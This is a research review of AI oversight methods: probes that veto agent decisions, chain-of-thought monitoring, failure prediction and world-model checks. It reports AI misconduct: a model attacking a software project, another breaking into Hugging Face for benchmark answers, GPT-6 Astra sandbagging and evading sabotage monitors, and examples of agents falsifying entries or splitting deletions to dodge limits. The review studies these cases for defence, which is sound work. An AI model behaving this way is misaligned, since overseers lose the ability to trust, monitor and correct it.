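A probe can't explain why the screen doesn't affect the decision, so the team used activation patching. They ran decider-4b on two versions of a case that differed in one detail, such as whether the log contained a claim of success. They then copied the features at one layer from one run into the other and measured how much of the difference in the final decision this reproduced.

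In the 32-layer model, copying the features before layer 16 had no effect. At layer 24, it reproduced 60% of the screen's effect on the phone tasks but only 25% of the claim's effect. By layer 30, the figure for the claim had risen to 62%. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the observation also affected the decision at earlier layers than the log did. This is stronger evidence than a probe's AUROC because the researchers changed the features and saw the decision change.

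*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that models often used a tool they didn't need or answered directly when they needed one, with mismatches in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. In most of these cases, a probe showed that the model's features correctly encoded whether it needed the tool, and the error arose between that encoding and the action. According to Deb and Krishnan, the directions that encode the need for a tool and the decision to use it diverge in later layers.

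### Using a probe to veto a decision

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues turned their probe into a safeguard called EVIGATE. Whenever the decision model chooses to stop, move on or buy, EVIGATE checks the probe's estimate of whether the last step worked. If the estimate is below a threshold, EVIGATE blocks the choice and the agent takes the best remaining option. In the Wi-Fi example, the agent would have to do something other than stop, such as tap the switch again. The check adds at most 2% to decision time.

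The team tested it in running agents and made 30% of the relevant actions fail silently, or 40% of first attempts in the phone tasks, which took place in a text simulator. These were the success rates:

| Safeguard | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| EVIGATE, fitted to the domain where the agent runs | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |
| Random vetoes at about the same rate | 77.6% | 58.2% | 4.5% |
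| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| EVIGATE, fitted to the offline test cases | Not tested | 58.2% | 2.5% |

EVIGATE improved success in every domain, but in ALFWorld its three-point lead over random vetoes could be due to chance. About 80% of the steps it checked there followed a real failure, so repeating the step was nearly always right. Asking the model a second question worked about as well in two domains but required an extra question for each decision. The probe's clearest advantage was in WebShop, but there the agent often wandered after a veto instead of selecting the missing option.

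The last row shows how poorly a probe can transfer. The probe fitted to the offline cases was almost perfect on new cases of the same kind, but in the running WebShop agent it vetoed 95% of purchases, and the success rate fell below that of an agent with no safeguard. The live transcripts included a written thought at every step and different sequences of pages, which the probe had not been fitted to. Fitting it to 480 labelled examples from the running agent fixed the problem, but a developer who changes the agent may have to collect new examples.

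Deleting the log isn't a good alternative, because the decision model also uses it to track progress. On the phone tasks, the model rejected 93% of correct decisions to stop when it didn't have the log. Training it on labelled phone cases cut its wrong stops from 91% to 47% in new apps, but did not help in ALFWorld or WebShop.

### Whether the probe does the inference itself

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it might learn to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues checked this by training a classifier on the words of the input alone. In ALFWorld and WebShop it also reached an AUROC of 1.00, because failed actions leave obvious traces such as "Nothing happens." The probes' perfect scores in these two domains are therefore no evidence of sophisticated inference, but they do show that the decision models failed to use evidence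 that was easy to find. On the phone tasks the word classifier reached only 0.59, well below the probes, though it used only word counts.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used a harder comparison. They trained probes on four open models to detect whether a request needs outside information, calculation or a change to the world. They also wrote requests with misleading wording. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. It sounds like a request to check live inventory, but it contains its own answer. The probes beat the best of the text classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings, by 20 to 24 percentage points, and were more accurate than the models' own written classifications. The study didn't test whether the models acted correctly.

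Sobotka and colleagues gave a linear classifier the raw facts of each game, such as the payoffs and past moves. It did no better than chance at inferring the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone), while the probes did much better. The models must therefore have done some of the inference. Estimating how often the opponent plays each action mostly requires counting, and the classifier did this almost as well as the probes.

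The 95% result relies on this last, easy estimate, so it is weak evidence that the models had worked out something hidden, but good evidence that they acted badly on information they had. The same pattern appeared when the team used the estimates the models stated in words, which involve no probe.

### Evidence from stronger models

Most of these models are small or open-weight, partly because outsiders can't get internal features from closed models such as GPT-5.4. Companies can study these features in their own models, as Anthropic did when it suppressed features associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues could not probe Jev, a closed decision model, but its choices showed the same bias: when the log recorded a failed step as a success, it went ahead in 88% to 99% of cases.

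Sobotka and colleagues found that acting on its stated beliefs would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of matrix games with two actions, but in 28.1% of those with three. Two models that reason before answering, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had little of the bias toward particular letters.

Reasoning also helps with simple decisions about tools. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested two versions of the open model Qwen3-235B on tasks that always required an outside tool. Sometimes the model correctly judged that it needed the tool but did not use it, and sometimes it wrongly judged that it did not need the tool but used it anyway. In the version without extended reasoning, the first error's share of cases was 42.6 percentage points higher than the second's, while in the reasoning version the difference was 2.0 points. The models in *STOCKTAKE* wrote down their reasoning every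 week and still responded badly to problems they had identified, so reasoning may help less when the agent must also judge how much to do and when.

A smaller gap between knowledge and action doesn't always mean a better agent. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions and measured how often they had the relevant knowledge but did not commit to a decision. The rate was 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus and 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini's rate was lower because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment. In medicine, recommending a further consultation instead of committing to a treatment can be the right choice.

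Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project may be a more serious example of the gap, since the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. But that answer doesn't establish that the model represented the harm while it was attacking. To find out, researchers would need to examine its features during the attack.

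## What an overseer can check: text, internal states or predicted outcomes

To stop an attack like Claude Mythos 5's, an overseer has to notice it while the agent is still working, which people can't do alone. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online AI library, to get the answers to a benchmark. A researcher who analysed the incident concluded that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. Programs and other models therefore have to do most of the checking and pass doubtful cases to people.

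Each use of a foundation model gives an overseer something different to inspect. A model that generates actions usually writes text along the way, a probe can take its internal features as input, and a world model can predict what an action would do before the agent takes it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

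### Why an accurate check still raises false alarms

Suppose a check catches 90% of an agent's bad actions and blocks only 2% of its good ones, and 1 action in 1,000 is bad. Over 100,000 actions, the results are:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good actions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

The check blocks about 22 good actions for each bad one it catches. If a person takes two minutes to review each blocked action, the reviews take about 70 hours. A reviewer who keeps seeing false alarms may also start approving everything.

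The ratio of good actions blocked to bad ones caught depends heavily on how common bad actions are. If 1 in 20 of the agent's deletions is bad, the same check, applied only to deletions, blocks about two good ones for every five bad ones it catches. Developers can therefore reserve the strictest checks for types of action that often go wrong or can't be undone. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference, because it doesn't depend on how rare bad actions are.

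### Reading what the agent writes

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this reasoning along with the tool calls and their results. Suppose a refund agent writes, "The customer hasn't proved who they are, but I'll enter 'verified' so the tool accepts the refund." The tool call alone looks ordinary, but a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect the false entry before the refund is issued.

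*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended monitoring models' chains of thought, but warned that this misses some misbehaviour and may not keep working. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed ways to measure how well such monitoring works. They found that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. However, longer reasoning also takes more computation.

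*A False Average* (2026) uses a narrower text check, in which a model receives an agent's reasoning, its commands and their outputs. The model reports only whether the agent claims in its reasoning an action or result that the commands and outputs don't show, so it doesn't have to judge the agent's intentions. This check can catch a coding agent that claims to have run tests when it ran none, but not an agent that accurately describes a harmful action.

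### Whether the reasoning drives the action

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is much less useful if something else drives its actions. One test puts a hint to the answer in the prompt and checks whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged less than 20% of the time that they had relied on the hint.

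A more direct test is to replace the agent's reasoning and observe its actions. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), small agents handled files in pairs of cases that differed only in whether a file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When the researchers gave it reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. In this task, the action followed the reasoning even when the rest of the transcript contradicted it.

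*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) proposes a similar standard for robots and cars. If someone changes a car's written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right, even if the camera image originally led it to stay in its lane.

These results are compatible, because a model doesn't always need its written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but that models also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Monitoring should therefore work better for complicated misbehaviour, such as a long attack that the agent has to plan in writing, than for simple misbehaviour, such as approving a refund that breaks the rules.

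*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. So a monitor that finds a sensible argument in the transcript still has to check the final decision.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when they knew someone was monitoring it. By September, this had changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without getting caught and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

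OpenAI says that it had mostly told the model to evade monitoring in these tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if the monitors relied on the models' reasoning, some of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

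The reasons for the change are disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra uses a looped design, which leaves some reasoning steps unwritten. Mills reports that OpenAI denies that Astra reasons in a hidden layer. The company says that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional.

OpenAI nevertheless expects the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) studies how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve the second. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but outside evidence also supports OpenAI's expectation. *Evidence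 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the unreleased models tested by the UK AI Security Institute, some faster than the institute expected.

Developers may be able to slow this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability an explicit training objective. But a model trained this way could learn to write reasoning that satisfies the monitor but doesn't drive its actions.

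### Forecasting failure from internal states

A probe can detect things that the agent doesn't write down. For example, the probe that vetoed premature decisions to stop estimated whether the agent's last step had worked. Other researchers have tried to predict, while an agent is still working, whether it will fail at the whole task. They often report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, which would make such predictors very useful.

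Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show that these scores can come mostly from recognising hard tasks. In their example, an agent tries two software tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores what the agent does and gives every run of the easy task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the hard task 90%. Its AUROC across all 20 runs is 0.90. But its AUROC within each task is 0.5, the same as guessing, because it gives all ten runs of a task the same score.

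The usual AUROC, which pools runs from many tasks, combines these two abilities:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task. In the collections of runs the team studied, w was less than 0.0007, so the pooled AUROC barely measured whether a predictor could distinguish a good run from a bad run of the same task.

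In 80,036 runs by coding agents, a predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.95 and a within-task AUROC of 0.50. A predictor given the first five turns of each run had a pooled AUROC of 0.69 and a within-task AUROC of 0.54.

The team also trained linear probes on the features of two open models, each of which had tried 500 software tasks ten times. Early in a run, the probes' average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models, about the same as guessing. For one model, the team tested a baseline that used only the length of the run so far, in tokens and turns. Its pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at every checkpoint, but it also did no better than guessing within tasks.

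The features may still contain a weak warning, since the study could not rule out a within-task AUROC slightly above chance (0.5). Warnings in the transcripts became clearer later in some runs, but they were much weaker for better agents. Across 17 models, predictors that read the transcripts had a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This may be why *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) had more success in separating good steps from bad ones. Its probes read the features of Llama 2 7B, a weak model by current standards.

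Stopping runs early doesn't save computation when the warnings are this weak. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a limited budget, stopping early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Ordering the tasks based on their difficulty and cost solved up to 3.5 times as many as taking them in turn. A less accurate predictor might be worth using if it prevented serious harm, but one that scores 0.51 would do little good even then.

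Probes seem better at reading an agent's current situation than at predicting how a run will end. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect when an agent should condense its history and when it needed something it had already dropped. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.77, compared with 0.75 and 0.55 for a baseline using history length and number of turns.

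### Finding the step that went wrong

After a run fails, an overseer needs to know which step caused the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, had language models read transcripts of failed runs and name the first decisive mistake. They also trained a probe to score each step from the reading model's features, and picked the step with the highest score. These results show how often each method found the right step:

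| Method | Short transcripts (about 9 steps) | Long transcripts (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, best prompt | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, probe | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Best frontier model, prompted | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The probe made a small model almost as good as GPT-5.6 Terra on short transcripts. The small model trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by more on long ones, but the percentages fit a test set of only 28 long transcripts, so the gap may be three transcripts. Even the best method missed the right step about half the time, so a person would still have to check its answer.

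Zheng and colleagues also strengthened the connection between the parts of the network that focus on the failing step and the parts that produce the answer. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on short transcripts to 30.2%, which suggests the model had information it wasn't using.

The probe reads the features of the model that reviews the transcript, not those of the agent that acted, so an overseer can use it on a closed agent. But it works only after the failure, and it can find only mistakes that leave some trace in the transcript.

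### Probes under adversarial conditions

A probe may also stop working when someone is trying to mislead the agent. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs of three small open models to detect incorrect tool calls, then tested them in ordinary conditions and in three adversarial ones.

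For Qwen2.5 14B, the probe's AUROC was about 0.70 in ordinary conditions and similar in two of the three adversarial ones. In the third, it fell to 0.43, meaning the probe tended to rate correct calls as riskier than incorrect ones. Simple measures of the model's uncertainty scored much higher, at 0.73 to 0.76. One of them is how often the model's answers agree when it is prompted for the same action several times, which can be measured without access to the model's features.

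The probe was significantly worse than the uncertainty measures only for this model in this condition, so the study doesn't show that probes generally fail under attack. It also tested whether tool calls were correct, not whether they were harmful. But a developer can't assume that a probe trained on ordinary mistakes will detect mistakes that an attacker causes.

### Checking an action by predicting its outcome

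A world model allows an overseer to check the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. The agent proposes an action, the world model predicts what would happen, and a program or another model estimates the risk of harm. The action goes ahead only if

P(harm | state, action) ≤ ε

where ε is a limit that people choose. Suppose a refund agent wants to run a command to remove duplicate orders. Its reasoning is honest and the command looks harmless, but the world model predicts that 3,000 genuine orders will disappear. This check can catch a mistake that the agent doesn't know it is making, which its reasoning would not reveal.

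In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a stricter version of this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their design has a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. If certainty isn't possible, the proof can instead show that the probability of harm is below some limit.

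A proof covers every case in the world model, not just the cases that somebody simulates. For example, the refund program used earlier to illustrate an environment written in code never checks whether the shop has already refunded an order, so calling it twice for the same order issues two refunds. A few simple tests might find nothing wrong, since the program correctly refuses refunds for orders delivered more than 30 days ago. A verifier that tried to prove that no order gets two refunds would fail, and could report those two calls as the reason.

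Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a different kind of checker in their 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system could then block any action whose predicted risk of harm is too high. They argue that a predictor without goals of its own would have no motive to deceive its overseers or help an agent evade them.

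Such a predictor would consider many theories instead of relying on the likeliest one. For the command that removes duplicate orders, it might have three:

| Theory of what the command does | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Removes only exact copies | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sometimes removes repeat purchases | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Removes every order by the same customer | 0.02 | 1 |

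The overall risk is 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.06, or 6%. With a limit of 1%, the predictor would block the command, even though the most likely theory predicts no harm.

### When the prediction is wrong

Both proposals depend on the world model, which may be wrong in the situations where mistakes do the most harm. Disasters are rare, so recorded data contains few examples of them, and tests of robot world models have found that the models predict too few failures. Suppose the shop fixes its refund program and proves that it never pays twice. If the real payment system sometimes pays twice when a connection drops, and the world model leaves this out, a customer can still get two payments even though the proof is correct.

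Considering several theories helps only if at least one of them includes the danger. Training can make the problem worse, because an agent may learn to exploit the world model's errors to get harmful actions approved, just as the refund agent learned to leave the order number empty.

These objections are weaker for narrow systems, such as payment software, where people can write down most of the rules and compare them with the real system. A specification for "harm" in general, or a world model that covers how people will react, is much harder to write. A predictor without goals can also become part of an agent if someone adds a program that carries out the action with the best predicted outcome.

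A checker that comes from the same foundation model as the agent may make the same wrong predictions. If both predict that the "archive" command keeps a copy of each file, when it actually deletes the files, the agent will propose the command and the checker will approve it. A world model extracted from the agent's own choices would have the same problem.

A checker that shares the agent's errors can also look better in tests than it is. Suppose it catches 90% of the bad actions that testers write, but 40 of the agent's 100 bad actions come from false beliefs that the checker shares. If it misses all 40 and catches 90% of the other 60, it catches only 54. It then blocks 37 good actions for each bad one it catches, instead of 22.

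### Which checks fail independently

The checks differ in what they require and in how well researchers have tested them:

| Check | Access needed | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | The full transcript, including the reasoning | A second model has to read everything | Better than watching actions alone, but models are getting harder to monitor this way |
| Internal states | The network's features and labelled examples | Little per action, but new labels when the agent changes | Good for some facts about the present, poor for early forecasts of failure, and sometimes unreliable under attack |
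| Predicted outcomes | The proposed action, the current state and a world model | Building the world model, then at least one prediction per action | Useful for looking a few steps ahead, but largely untested on rare disasters |

Reading text takes substantial compute. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use outside the company has a "significant compute cost".

Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent proposes 100 bad actions and 100,000 good ones, and two checks with independent errors each catch 90% of the bad actions and block 2% of the good ones. If either check can block an action, together they catch 99 bad actions but block about 3,960 good ones. If both must agree to block an action, they catch 81 bad actions and block about 40 good ones. If the checks instead miss the same ten bad actions, adding the second one catches no additional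 bad actions.

Combining a reasoning monitor with a fixed program that checks predicted effects is promising because the program doesn't depend on what the agent writes, and the monitor can catch harm that the program's rules leave out, which the agent may mention in its reasoning. For example, the program could block any command that deletes more than ten orders, while the monitor looks for signs that the agent is splitting a large deletion into small ones to get around the limit.

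Reading an agent's reasoning and probing its features are not fully independent checks, because if the agent misinterprets a command, its text and its features may contain the same mistake. A probe is more likely to add information when the features encode a fact that the text omits. The combination of checks is weakest when one foundation model serves as the agent, the monitor and the world model, because a single error in that model could make every check fail.

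Most of these studies measure each check's accuracy separately, which doesn't show how often two checks miss the same action. To find out, a developer can collect the agent's own bad actions that one check missed and count how many the other catches. For example, if the first check misses 10 of the agent's 100 bad actions and the second catches 2 of those 10, together they catch 92%. If the second check had caught 90% of the bad actions written by testers, that result alone would have suggested a combined rate of 99%.
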